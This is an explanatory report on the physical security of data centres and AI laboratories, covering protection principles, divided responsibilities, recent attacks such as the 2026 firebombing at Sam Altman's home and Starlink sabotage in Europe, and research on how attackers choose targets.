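# Physical security of data centres and AI laboratories against attack

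## What has to be protected and how physical protection works

Physical security means protecting the buildings, equipment and people of data centres and AI laboratories against attackers who come in person or send a weapon instead. It overlaps with cybersecurity, which deals with attacks over a network, because someone with physical access to a server can bypass many of the defences against attacks from the internet. An AI laboratory is a company or institute that trains the most capable AI models, including its offices and staff. Its most valuable possession is usually its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies them has the model.

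### The parts of a data centre and of a laboratory

The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2025) defines a data centre as a facility that houses and runs large computer systems. Some are closets in an office. Industry analysts call a site "hyperscale" when it has at least 5,000 servers and draws more than 100 megawatts, roughly what 80,000 American homes use. The sites that train leading AI models are even larger. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will need about as much electricity as Seattle and cost about $32 billion to build and equip.

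Most of that money goes into the computing halls, where the chips sit in cabinets called racks. The halls also hold a model's weights while it is training or answering users. One common AI rack is a little over two metres tall, holds 72 chips and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. This produces so much heat in a small space that builders have to cool the chips with liquid, which passes the heat to water and then to large machines outdoors. Those machines show up on satellite images, and Epoch AI concludes that a big site is hard to hide, so defenders should assume that every attacker knows where it is.

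Power comes from the public grid, on-site gas plants, or both, with batteries and diesel generators as backup. Data travels in and out through cables, and many sites have a "meet-me room" where the networks of different companies join. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises organisations on terrorism and state threats, treats that room as part of a customer's boundary in *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners* (2023), even though the customer does not control it. Guards watch cameras and alarms from one control room, and engineers in another run the building management system, which governs cooling, ventilation, power and fire equipment. NPSA advises operators to keep that system out of reception and guest areas, because a disruption to any of these functions could cause an outage.

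The offices of an AI laboratory are mostly city buildings with a street door, a reception desk, deliveries and visitors, and anyone can look up their addresses. The laboratory's leaders are public figures, and strangers can sometimes find their homes. KQED reported that in April 2026 police arrested a man outside OpenAI's headquarters and accused him of attacking the home of the chief executive, Sam Altman, and threatening to burn the headquarters down. The main things to protect in an office are the people, their knowledge and, often, computers from which staff can reach the weights, rather than expensive machinery.

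### Four kinds of loss

Attackers can hurt people, interrupt a service, destroy equipment, or steal model weights and other secrets, and one attack may do several of these at once. A measure that prevents one kind of loss often does nothing to prevent another, so a site that has only "good security" in general may protect the wrong thing.

The most obvious harm is harm to people. About five months before the attack on Altman's home, callers told police that a man had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices in San Francisco and murder people. OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place, Fortune (2026) reported. Protecting staff from such a threat depends on early warning, a way to reach every employee at once, and somewhere safe to wait for the police. A fence around a computing hall does not help. Staff also need protection outside the office, because they go home in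 the evening.

A data centre's service can fail without an attack or physical damage. In October 2021 a misconfigured piece of network equipment disrupted the connections between Meta's data centres, and Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went down for more than six hours. *Data centre security* (2023), by NPSA and the National Cyber Security Centre, reports that Meta could not fix the fault remotely and had to send engineers to the sites. Deliberate interference with power or cables could have the same effect. Protecting against such outages requires a second power supply, separate cable routes, another site that can take over the work, and enough engineers who can get in quickly. However, entry rules strict enough to stop a thief may also delay the engineers and lengthen an outage.

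Destroyed equipment takes much longer to put right. A fire in March 2021 destroyed one of the four data centres on the Strasbourg campus of OVHcloud, a French cloud company, and damaged another. OVHcloud told its clients, including the French government, to activate their disaster recovery plans. Clients with a copy of their data elsewhere were in a better position. Protecting against fire requires suppression equipment and distance between buildings. Protecting against arson also requires responders who arrive before the fire takes hold, because arresting the arsonist later does not save the equipment.

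Model weights can be stolen by copying them, which leaves the originals in place. For example, a contractor with a valid badge could copy a file in a computing hall at night and go home without setting off an alarm or interrupting the service, and the laboratory would still have its model. Sprinklers do not protect against this kind of theft, and a second site, if anything, gives thieves another place to steal from.

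NPSA recommends different models of protection against forcible and quiet attacks because, it says, the attackers succeed in different ways. An arsonist can succeed in full view, whereas a spy generally wants the victim never to find out. Against forcible attack, NPSA's advice is to deter, detect and delay, which means looking strong from outside, noticing the attack as early as possible, and holding the attacker up until help comes. Against quiet attack such as espionage, it advises barriers, access control and detection, with the layers as close to the asset as possible and the emphasis on detection instead of delay.

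That reasoning only partly applies to model weights. A government can change a plan after discovering that it was stolen, but a laboratory cannot recall a copied model, so it has to detect the theft before the copy leaves. The thief also doesn't need to enter the building. In the theft that the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed in 2015, intruders took records on millions of federal employees through the agency's networks. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the US think tank New America, divides AI data centre security into six layers, and physical access is only one of them. The others include hardware, networks, and the model and its data.

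### Deterrence, detection, delay, response and recovery

Security engineers use the term physical protection system for the people, procedures and equipment that together detect, delay and stop an attacker. Much of the vocabulary comes from the protection of nuclear material. Sandia National Laboratories' *Critical Components of the Physical Protection System (PPS)* (2013), a training module for civilian sites with nuclear or radiological material, describes two strategies, deterring adversaries from attacking and defeating those who attack anyway.

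Deterrence means that a would-be attacker judges the site too difficult and stays away. Nobody can measure it well, because a quiet year at a guarded site might mean that the guards frightened someone off or that no one considered attacking. *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed* (Purvis, 2013) reports that Mary Lynn Garcia, who wrote a standard textbook on the subject, gives deterrence little value in securing an asset. NPSA is more favourable and points out that deterrent measures can be cheap. The two positions are partly compatible. Visible security is worth having where it costs little, but a site that relies on it has no defence against an attacker who is not deterred.

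Detection means sensing an intrusion and confirming that the alarm is real. A sensor trips, a signal reaches the control room, and a person checks whether the cause is an intruder or something harmless, such as an animal. According to the Sandia National Laboratories module, "An alarm without assessment is not detection." A long gap between the alarm and the check lowers the chance of detection, presumably because the intruder has moved on by the time anyone looks. Nuisance alarms also make responders less willing to keep responding, according to the USDA Forest Service's *Electronic Physical Security Toolbox*.

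Delay is the time that barriers add to an attack after it has been detected. Walls, locked doors and cages all add to it, and so can guards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a barrier holds an intruder for ten minutes and the police need eight to arrive. If a guard confirms the alarm just as the intruder starts on the barrier, the police arrive two minutes before the intruder gets through. If nobody notices until the intruder is through, none of those ten minutes count as delay. Sandia's rule is therefore to place delay behind detection, and designers build on it when they calculate whether responders will arrive before the attacker finishes. An unwatched barrier gives responders no extra time, but it still keeps out casual trespassers and forces serious intruders to prepare.

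Response is the arrival of people able to stop the attacker. Sandia National Laboratories divides this into interruption (reaching the right place in time) and neutralisation (defeating the attacker once there). A single unarmed guard who arrives in time may be able to stop a vandal but not an armed group. The USDA Forest Service denies that locks, alarms and cameras protect anything: "Trained humans who respond to alarms provide the protection." This is too strong, because a locked gate is enough to stop some trespassers, but it is about right for an attacker who persists.

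Recovery means restoring service and replacing what the attack took away. It is not among Sandia's three functions, understandably, since a plan for protecting nuclear material should not rely on recovering from its theft. Data centres can rely on recovery more. The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* (2026), from a trade body for security firms, include duplicate equipment, backup power, and plans for a near-immediate fallback to other sites, with the backup systems isolated so that one event does not compromise both. Moving computing work to another site, which engineers call failover, can restore an interrupted service and keep customers served during the months it takes to replace destroyed equipment. It cannot recover stolen weights or undo an injury. It may also be less ready than its owners think, because companies have had few real-world chances to practise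 it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026).

### Who is responsible for what

No single organisation performs all these functions, and the split depends first on who owns the building. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes enterprise data centres, which a company owns and runs for itself, from colocation centres, where customers rent space or equipment, and cloud centres, whose computers customers use remotely. An AI laboratory may well be a customer, so it may not employ the guards who protect its model weights. Anthropic, for instance, shares Project Rainier with Amazon.

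The operator is usually responsible for protecting the perimeter, the site and the building, according to NPSA. A company that runs its own data centre sets the level of protection from its own assessment of the risk. Other operators set it to satisfy existing customers and attract new ones. Bloomberg Government reported in April 2026 that security requirements in the United States had come largely from data centre owners, and that the Trump administration had given no sign of wanting new rules specific to data centres. The Security Industry Association wants security staff involved before anyone buys land or signs a lease, because the location determines the neighbours, the jurisdiction and how far the police have to travel.

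The tenant protects its own equipment and data, mainly through encryption and extra controls around its racks. It should also ask the data centre's owner how the site is protected. According to NPSA's *Data centre security for users further information* (2022), owners should be able to demonstrate a layered approach to physical security, and NPSA advises them to give customers the details under a non-disclosure agreement when a contract goes out to tender. Equinix, a large colocation company, publishes a list of what it does for its public-sector customers and what they must do for themselves, which Thatcher and Aslam (2025) call a shared responsibility model in *Securing Critical Infrastructure for the Public Sector*. Such a list is useful mainly for places where the two parties' responsibilities meet, such as the door between a common corridor and a tenant's room, because each party can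 easily assume that the other is watching it.

The power company protects its own lines and substations, and the operator protects the batteries and generators on its side of the connection. Some operators now build their own substations or gas plants, which makes them less dependent on the power company's security but gives them more to guard.

Armed response comes mostly from the local police. Sandia National Laboratories assumes this even for sites with nuclear material. Goldenberg (2026), in *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, argues that police chiefs and sheriffs need to be involved, and need the industry's support to plan and train. That involvement matters because about two thirds of new American data centres are going to rural areas, according to an article by Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars for the Modern War Institute at West Point, and a rural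 sheriff may have only a few deputies on duty for a very large county. The FBI has increased its contact with operators, but sharing warnings does not provide an armed response within minutes.

None of these parties can stop missiles or military drones. American operators may not lawfully put surface-to-air missiles around their buildings, as Network World's *War in Middle East raises concerns about physical data center security* (2026) points out, so this defence falls to the armed forces. Vogt and Kollars, who teach at the US Naval War College, recommend that commanders consider how to defend data centres in a conflict. Civilian policy is also unsettled. CyberScoop reported that some witnesses at a congressional hearing in April 2026 suggested making data centres a separate sector of critical infrastructure, the facilities that a government formally lists as essential. Private companies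 own much of this infrastructure, while the public often shares the risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). An owner that considers only its own losses will therefore tend to buy too little protection.

### Why the subject became urgent in 2026

Until 2026, most of this concerned only specialists. In March of that year, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf, and Iran then declared eighteen technology companies legitimate military targets. In the United States, someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis official who had backed a local data centre, and the attack on Altman's home followed the same spring. In June, the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) named physical attack, power disruption and cyberattack as the most acute threats to AI data centres. By November, Rajic's *Data Is Physical; Its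 Security Must Be, Too* (2026) had urged policymakers to consider protecting the buildings. The amount at stake in each building was also growing. The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Thirteen large American sites held about 15% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

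## Who has attacked AI companies and data centres on the ground

Few people are publicly known to have attacked the AI industry in person. Leaving aside military strikes in the Gulf, which are a different kind of threat, most attackers chose targets other than data centres: a chief executive's home, a city councillor's front door, a city's power cables and a satellite station. The clearest exception is a 2021 plot to bomb a data centre, which the FBI broke up before the plotter had a working bomb. Some of the later cases are still before the courts and others have no publicly known culprit, so the attackers' motives are often only alleged or guessed at.

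### Lone attackers

Seth Pendley, a 28-year-old Texan, told a contact over an encrypted messaging app that he meant to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia, according to the US Department of Justice. A member of the public had already alerted the FBI in January 2021 to his alarming posts on a forum for militia supporters. Pendley had also boasted of going to the US Capitol on 6 January. He thought the data centre served the FBI, the CIA and other agencies, and he expected the attack to knock out about 70% of the internet. He hoped to provoke those in power into a reaction that would turn Americans against what he saw as a dictatorship.

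The contact was passing all this to the FBI, and introduced Pendley to an undercover FBI employee posing as an explosives supplier. In April 2021 the employee gave Pendley dummy devices, and agents arrested him. He pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison.

Pendley's figure of 70% was far too high, because Amazon runs its Virginia cloud from many buildings. Destroying one would still have disrupted customers' services and perhaps killed staff. Pendley was stopped because a stranger read some posts and reported them, and he never got far enough to test the building's own protection. It is hard to know how far he would have got alone, since the only devices he obtained came from the FBI.

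Federal prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, of travelling to San Francisco to kill Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, according to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026). He allegedly threw an incendiary device at Altman's home at about four in the morning on 10 April 2026, set an outside gate alight, and fled on foot. Authorities allege that less than an hour later he was at OpenAI's headquarters, threatening to burn it down (Fortune, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, 2026). He struck the glass doors with a chair and said he wanted to kill anyone inside, according to the FBI's complaint, cited in Gold's *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's house charged with attempted murder*. Police arrested him there. Nobody was hurt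 at either place.

A security guard was at the home and a camera recorded someone throwing the device, but neither prevented the attack. San Francisco police said the officers who went to the headquarters recognised the man as the suspect from the earlier fire. If the allegations are right, he was free for most of an hour after the fire and used that time to travel to the headquarters, the company's best-known address. A laboratory whose chief executive has just been attacked at home therefore has good reason to warn its offices immediately, even before the attacker is identified.

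Other laboratories also had reason to worry. Prosecutors say Moreno-Gama had written against AI companies and was carrying a document with the names and addresses of AI executives, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The FBI's complaint also describes writing about the danger of AI causing human extinction. His public defender said in April that he was having a mental health crisis at the time of the attack and that prosecutors had overcharged him, according to the Associated Press' *Attorney says suspect in attack on OpenAI CEO's home was in midst* (2026). By July, the defence was describing his condition as acute psychosis.

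Judge Kenneth Wine accepted that Moreno-Gama might have been ill that night but kept him in custody as a danger to the public, citing among other things the "lengthy" time he had spent planning, according to Courthouse News. Someone who is ill can still prepare an attack, and a security team has to deal with that preparation whatever a court eventually decides about the illness.

It is not certain that the attacker acted alone. In June police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned a San Francisco hotel two days before the attack to request a late checkout for Moreno-Gama. They thought she might be a co-conspirator, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026). The request is weak evidence of a conspiracy, and she may have known nothing about any plan.

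No court had convicted Moreno-Gama by July 2026. He faces eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for the guard. The San Francisco district attorney said the state charges carry 19 years to life in prison (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson on 5 May (Rodriguez, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*, 2026). He also faces federal charges concerning explosives and an unregistered firearm. At a hearing on 8 July, a state judge set the preliminary hearing for 19 August, when prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial. The court also heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which is treatment instead of prosecution. His public defender said the defence was not seeking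 it for the time being.

Two days after the firebombing, somebody fired a gun near Altman's home. Police arrested two people on suspicion of negligently discharging a firearm, an accusation that does not imply they were shooting at Altman or cared about AI. News reports covered the two events together. An OpenAI security team would have been right to treat the gunfire as a possible second attack at the time, but a later count of attacks on AI companies should probably exclude it unless prosecutors show that the house was the target.

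In early April 2026, somebody fired thirteen shots at the Indianapolis home of a city-county councillor who had supported a local data centre, and left a note that read "No Data Centers". Nobody was hurt. If the note is sincere, the gunman wanted to punish or frighten the councillor for his vote on the project. Site security could not have protected him, because the data centre had not been built and he did not work for the company. It is unclear whether developers owe any protection to officials who approve their projects, and paying for a councillor's security could look like bribery.

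### Organised groups

Early on 3 January 2026, arsonists burned high-voltage cables in south-west Berlin, cutting off electricity to about 45,000 households and more than 2,000 businesses in freezing weather. Emergency services set up generators and warm shelters. The grid operator restored power in stages and finished on 7 January, more than four days after the attack.

A group calling itself the Vulkangruppe, or "volcano group", claimed the attack in a letter that the authorities judged authentic. The group presented it as a blow against the fossil fuel industry and complained about how much energy AI and its data centres consume. Left-wing extremists around Berlin have used the name, with variations, since 2011 to claim arson against power lines, railways and data cables. In March 2024 a Vulkangruppe claimed a fire at a pylon that supplied Tesla's factory outside the city. The fire stopped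 production there for about a week.

German federal prosecutors took over the investigation of the January fire within days, on suspicion of terrorism and other offences. Later that month the federal government offered a reward of one million euros for information, so the police had evidently not yet caught those responsible. The Vulkangruppe may not be a single organisation. Anyone can use the name, and the people who signed the 2026 letter may never have met those who signed the earlier ones.

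The fire was poorly targeted as an attack on AI companies, since it mainly left householders without heating and AI was one of several complaints in the letter. It still matters to those companies because a data centre on the same cables would have lost grid power without anyone coming near its fence, and would have had to run on generators for days. The Tesla fire is the closer precedent, because the arsonists targeted one company and stopped its work from outside the site.

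### Suspected agents of states

The best-documented recent sabotage of digital infrastructure in Europe targeted Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. Starlink's ground stations connect its satellites to networks on land. They are similar targets to data centres because they contain valuable electrical equipment, serve customers in several countries and often have few people on site.

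A fire at a Starlink station south of Warsaw on the evening of 23 September 2026 destroyed the distribution panel that connects to the antennas, according to Meduza's *Starlink ground station catches fire near Warsaw* (2026). The station helps provide internet access across Central and Eastern Europe, including Ukraine. A Polish deputy prime minister spoke almost immediately of signs of "hybrid warfare", meaning hostile acts by a state that stop short of open war. The next day, Olech (2026) cautioned in *Starlink station fire in Poland. Possibile slowdown in Ukraine* that this claim still needed evidence.

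German officers arrested two Turkish citizens over the fire on 12 October at Poland's request, and Germany had handed them over by 3 December, according to PCh24.pl's *Turcy podpalili stację Starlink?* (2026). On 8 December Polish prosecutors announced charges of sabotage on behalf of Russian intelligence, with a possible life sentence for espionage. The prosecutors allege that the men wanted to disrupt Starlink in Poland and its neighbours, especially Ukraine, to weaken the state and make the public feel less safe. A third man, whom German investigators suspect of ordering the fire from Germany, has been in custody there since early November, according to Nasz Dziennik's *Prokuratura* (2026).

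The damage is established, and prosecutors think they can prove who lit the fire, but Russia's involvement is still only alleged. Poland's minister for the intelligence services, Tomasz Siemoniak, said in October that he had "no doubt" about it, but no court has tested that claim. The trial of the two men may not settle it. Russia often works through proxies, and some of those caught say they did not know that Moscow had hired them, according to ABC News' *Poland blames Starlink sabotage on Russia* (2026), an Associated Press report. Even a full confession from the two men might identify only whoever paid them. The case against the suspected organiser in Germany could provide more evidence about Russia's role.

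On 18 October, less than four weeks after the Polish fire, somebody tried to burn Starlink equipment at a company in Vilnius, Lithuania. The authorities had already warned the company of possible attacks and increased its security, according to Daily Baltic's *Arson attempt targets Lithuanian company storing Starlink equipment* (2026). Daily Baltic's *Police identify two suspects in attempted Starlink arson in Vilnius* (2026) reported that staff put out a fire inside the fenced site before the fire brigade arrived, and that a senior police officer credited a security worker's quick response with saving the equipment. The service was not interrupted. The head of Lithuania's crisis management centre expected that losing the equipment would have caused some disruption, but other stations were available, according to Daily Baltic's *Police investigate attempted arson of Starlink equipment in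 Vilnius* (2026).

Lithuanian prosecutors have since accused two men of terrorism offences, according to TVP World's *Lithuania charges two suspects with terrorism over Starlink arson attack* (2026). Both live in Germany, where police were holding them at the end of October. They had no known ties to Lithuania and had arrived the day before the fire. Investigators also connect them with an attempt on Starlink equipment in Bulgaria, and believe that different members of the same group carried out the Polish attack, according to Daily Baltic's *Two men suspected of terrorism over Starlink arson attempts* (2026). The Lithuanians have been more careful than the Poles about Russia's role, and speak of possible links.

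The warning and the guard probably contributed to the difference between Warsaw and Vilnius, but two fires are too few to be sure. The police think that different people lit them, so the second pair may simply have been less competent. It is clearer that local police are unlikely to know suspects who arrive one day and leave the next, and that a site has little chance of noticing them scouting the fence over several weeks. An operator facing such attackers depends heavily on warnings from intelligence services in other countries.

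### How often attacks happen

Commercial directories list several thousand data centres in the United States and more than ten thousand worldwide. If there were 4,000 American sites throughout the six years from 2021 to 2026, and Pendley's plot was the only serious one against any of them, the rate would be one plot per 24,000 site-years. At that rate, an operator with ten data centres would face a plot, successful or not, once every 2,400 years on average.

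That figure is not a safe basis for planning, because it assumes that the public record is complete, and there is no particular reason to think so for American data centres. US power companies have to report physical attacks to the Department of Energy, but data centres have no comparable public register, and an operator that finds a cut fence or a burned cable may prefer to keep it from customers and competitors. The police may also stop a plot early and charge the plotter with something minor that no reporter connects with data centres.

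Estimates of how often suspected Russian activity occurs in Europe differ widely. The Associated Press has tracked more than 210 incidents since February 2022 that Western officials link to Russia, against targets of every kind. That is a little under one a week for the whole continent. Siemoniak said in October that such activity occurs every week in Poland, and that the same is true of other European countries. If he is right, the true number must be several times higher than the Associated Press's. He may be including much smaller acts, or ones that never became public. As a minister responsible for intelligence services, he also has some interest in a large number.

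The definition of an attack matters at least as much. On a strict count, covering only deliberate violence against an AI laboratory, its staff or a data centre, this section has two cases: Pendley's plot and the April attack on Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters. A looser count would add the Indianapolis shooting, the Berlin fire and the Starlink cases, and perhaps the self-driving cars that rioters burned in Los Angeles in June 2025. It might also include covert crimes. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reported that a former OpenAI engineer is accused of planting a hidden recording device. Incidents at building sites are harder to classify, because thieves steal copper there for money and fires start by accident. The day after the Polish fire, investigators could describe it only as possible arson. A count based on early news reports will include some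 accidents and miss some attacks that looked like accidents.

Motive can stay uncertain even after a thorough investigation. On Christmas Day 2020 a man blew up his camper van outside an AT&T building in Nashville, killing himself and cutting off telephone and internet service across the region. The FBI concluded that he had acted alone and meant to kill himself, and found no broader political aim. The bombing clearly belongs in a count of explosions at network buildings, but it may not belong in a count of attacks motivated by hatred of technology companies.

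An average over all sites also hides the differences between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5,000 data centres suffer ten attacks in five years, or one per 2,500 site-years. If eight of the ten attacks hit the 20 most famous sites, the rate is about one attack every twelve years at each of those sites and about one every 12,000 years at each of the other 4,980. A security manager who applied the average to a famous site would underestimate its risk by a factor of 200.

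There are far fewer AI laboratories than data centres, and OpenAI alone had two serious events in about five months, the threat to its offices in November 2025 and the April attack. That is a high rate for one company, but it would be wrong to apply it to every laboratory. OpenAI is the example here because people threatened and attacked it, and most laboratories and their leaders are less famous. For a company as prominent as OpenAI, though, the rate is a better starting point than any figure for data centres in general.

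Most of the cases here date from 2026. Attacks may be becoming more common, which is plausible given the growing number of data centres and the arguments over them. Reporters may also have started looking for them. A few years ago, gunfire near a rich man's house in San Francisco would have been reported as local news, with no mention of AI. There are too few cases to tell how much of the increase is real, but an operator that relied on the average since 2021 would be assuming that there has been no real increase.

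## Why attackers choose one target over another

Losing a data centre would set an AI company back much further than damage to an office or a house, yet most of the recent attackers chose other targets. Research on terrorism gives several reasons for such choices. Most of it concerns organised groups between the 1960s and the 2000s, so it applies only loosely to arsonists hired by a state or to lone attackers. Still, groups and individuals alike must choose among several possible targets, with limited means and some risk of arrest.

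### How attackers narrow down the choice

Drake (1996), in *The factors which influence the selection of physical targets by terrorist groups*, distinguishes the physical target, which a group attacks, from the psychological target, the people whose behaviour the group wants to change. When the Provisional IRA killed Lord Mountbatten, a retired naval commander and relative of the Queen, in 1979, the psychological target was the British government and an international audience. A member of the IRA's ruling council later said the group had not hated Mountbatten as a person.

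In Drake's model, ideology comes first, because it determines whom the group considers guilty. Strategy then narrows these targets to the ones most likely to produce the reaction the group wants. Practical limits narrow the choice further: the group's skill and resources, what its supporters will tolerate, pressure from the police, and the protection around each target. In 1978 the Red Brigades, an Italian communist group, kidnapped the former prime minister Aldo Moro. Drake attributes their choice of Moro over two other senior politicians partly to his predictable routine and weaker protection. Security made a difference because any of the three would have served the group's purpose.

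Drake argues in *The Role of Ideology in Terrorists' Target Selection* that ideology also lets attackers blame their victims, or other people, for the violence. Hardly anyone who fears AI would attack anybody. But a violent person who believes that AI companies are about to cause a catastrophe could regard almost anyone who helps them as guilty, including an engineer, an investor or a councillor who votes for a data centre. Such an attacker would have many potential targets, most of whom have no guards.

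The risk of capture matters to attackers who want to get away. *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking* (Landes, 1978) reports that the American authorities caught about 60% of aircraft hijackers in 1972 and all of them from 1973 to 1976, when hijackings fell substantially. Courts had also begun to impose much longer sentences, so the greater chance of capture may not explain the whole fall. *Testing a rational choice model of airline hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) likewise found fewer new attempts once metal detectors and police at checkpoints made capture more likely. Attackers typically keep several targets in mind and choose the one with the fewest risks, according to the *TRACK research briefing*, although fear and nerves can distort their judgement.

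Protection deters some attackers much less than others. It may not deter someone who expects to die in the attack, and Drake found that some groups chose guarded targets because getting through would prove their strength. One IRA member recalled that his unit counted every bomb it got past the security barriers in Derry as a victory. An operator that boasts that its data centre is impregnable may therefore attract the occasional attacker who would have ignored a site with a plain fence.

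Lack of skill rules out some targets, but attackers can misjudge both their own abilities and the target. Seth Pendley thought bombing one data centre would knock out most of the internet. A defender who considers only what an attack could achieve will overlook attackers like him.

The effect attackers hope for is harder to establish, because their public statements are partly propaganda. *Exploring Terrorist Targeting Preferences* (Libicki, Chalk and Sisson, 2007), a study for the research institute RAND, used 14 major attacks, a survey of experts and al Qaeda's own statements to test four explanations of the group's choice of targets. Its leaders might have wanted to frighten the United States into changing its policies, to damage the American economy, or to attract recruits and supporters. Or local groups might have been following their own agendas with some encouragement from al Qaeda.

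The aims of spreading fear and causing economic damage best explained al Qaeda's choice of targets, while the aim of winning recruits explained it less well. Most of the attacks after September 2001 fitted the explanation about local groups. These results are evidence against the common assumption that terrorists want attention above all else. However, they cover only one organisation, which had far more money and training than a lone attacker. Someone who cannot hope to damage an economy may care more about being noticed.

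### Disabling and symbolic attacks

A disabling attack is meant to stop something from working, and it fails if the target keeps running. In a symbolic attack, the attacker chooses the target mainly for what it stands for, so a small fire may be enough. Drake also writes of symbolic targets, but his "functional" category differs from disabling attacks because it covers people or things that threaten the group itself, such as a detective investigating it. He stresses that one target can serve several purposes. Moro, for example, was both a symbol of his party and a hostage whom the Red Brigades hoped to exchange for prisoners.

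Earlier attacks on computing and technical research show the same mixture of practical and symbolic motives. In August 1970 four opponents of the Vietnam War bombed Sterling Hall at the University of Wisconsin. Their target was the Army Mathematics Research Center, which occupied part of the building and worked for the US Army. They wanted to stop military research and to punish the university for its part in the war, of which the centre was a visible sign. The explosion killed Robert Fassnacht, a physicist who had nothing to do with the centre, and injured three other people. It wrecked much of the physics department but did comparatively little damage to the centre.

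A French group called CLODO, short for a committee to "liquidate or subvert" computers, sabotaged computer companies and offices around Toulouse between 1980 and 1983. Its members said they worked in computing, and the police never publicly identified them. They objected to computers as tools for surveillance and control. In a statement written as an interview, they described the attacks as mainly propaganda but added that the damage caused real delays. CLODO destroyed machines and records, so its targets would have needed backups even if the attacks were mainly symbolic.

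Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, killed three people and injured 23 with bombs between 1978 and 1995. His victims included the owner of a computer shop, a computer scientist at Yale, an advertising executive and a timber lobbyist. He said he wanted to bring down industrial society, but killing these people could not have done that, and his campaign could have disabled very little. He chose most of them as symbols of that society. He also sought publicity, and used the threat of more deaths to get a long essay into a national newspaper.

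In 2011 a Mexican group that admired Kaczynski, Individualidades Tendiendo a lo Salvaje ("individuals tending towards the wild"), claimed a series of attacks on universities over nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small structures. In August a bomb injured two academics, a computer scientist and a robotics researcher, at a campus of the Monterrey Institute of Technology near Mexico City. The group said it chose the computer scientist because he ran a technology-transfer centre at a university investing in nanotechnology, so his job and employer were enough to make him a target whether or not he did the research the group feared.

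These attackers often hurt someone other than the person or institution they blamed. Fassnacht happened to be working in the targeted building, the robotics researcher was helping a colleague, and Kaczynski's last victim opened a parcel meant for his predecessor. An AI laboratory that protects only its famous leaders leaves their assistants, families and mail handlers exposed. Tenants of a shared building also have reason to know who their neighbours are.

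### Whether protection moves attacks elsewhere

Target substitution is an attacker's move to an easier target after the first is protected. Drake describes three ways attackers can respond to a well-protected target: give up, attack it by another method, or attack something else. If they always attacked something else, protecting one building would only shift attacks to others.

The best-known evidence comes from the metal detectors that American and other airports installed from January 1973. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, used quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988 to test whether some types of attack rose as others fell when governments introduced any of six policies. Their statistical model predicted each type of attack from past counts of every type. After airports installed the detectors, hijackings and incidents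 involving diplomats fell, while kidnappings, sieges with hostages and assassinations rose.

*For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, a University of Alabama article about Enders's work, says other complicated attacks replaced hijackings one for one. *Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006) pooled five studies of airport security, with similar results. CrimeSolutions, a US government guide to research on crime prevention, reports these as about 6.25 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per unit of time. The combined change was not statistically significant.

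These figures are consistent with full substitution but do not prove it. The net increase of about half an attack per period is small enough to be chance, so a modest overall fall or rise is also possible. The five studies are not very independent, since four of them used data from the same two decades. Only about 20 of Enders and Sandler's quarters came before the detectors, and much else changed in international terrorism after 1973. Counting attacks also gives a kidnapping the same weight as the hijacking of a full aircraft. In the 1970s, kidnappings caused more casualties than hijackings, according to *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023), so the switch may have made matters worse for the victims.

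Embassies are a closer comparison for an AI laboratory because diplomats and AI researchers both leave their protected workplaces at the end of the day. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler report that after the United States strengthened its embassies in the 1970s and 1980s, attacks on embassy grounds fell while attacks on American diplomats elsewhere rose. Enders and Sandler found that the fortification led in the long run to fewer sieges and more assassinations.

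Criminologists have mostly found less substitution, which they call displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing cites a review by Guerette and Bowers of 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks, lighting and cameras. Displacement appeared in 26% of their 574 comparisons. In 27%, crime also fell in places or at times that the measure did not cover, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. This can happen when offenders do not know exactly where the extra security ends. Where crime did move, the increase elsewhere tended to be smaller than the reduction the measure achieved. The percentages are only a general guide, according to the Center's *Appendix A*, because the reviewers recorded whether results were "consistent with" displacement and could not establish its cause.

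Other reviews agree that displacement is not inevitable. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, concluded that police operations in particular areas were more likely to reduce crime in the surrounding streets than to increase it. *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, from the British security research centre CREST, found signs of displacement in 38 of the 69 studies that looked for it. It found signs of diffusion, in which the benefits spread beyond the measure's target, in 30 of the 33 studies that looked for that.

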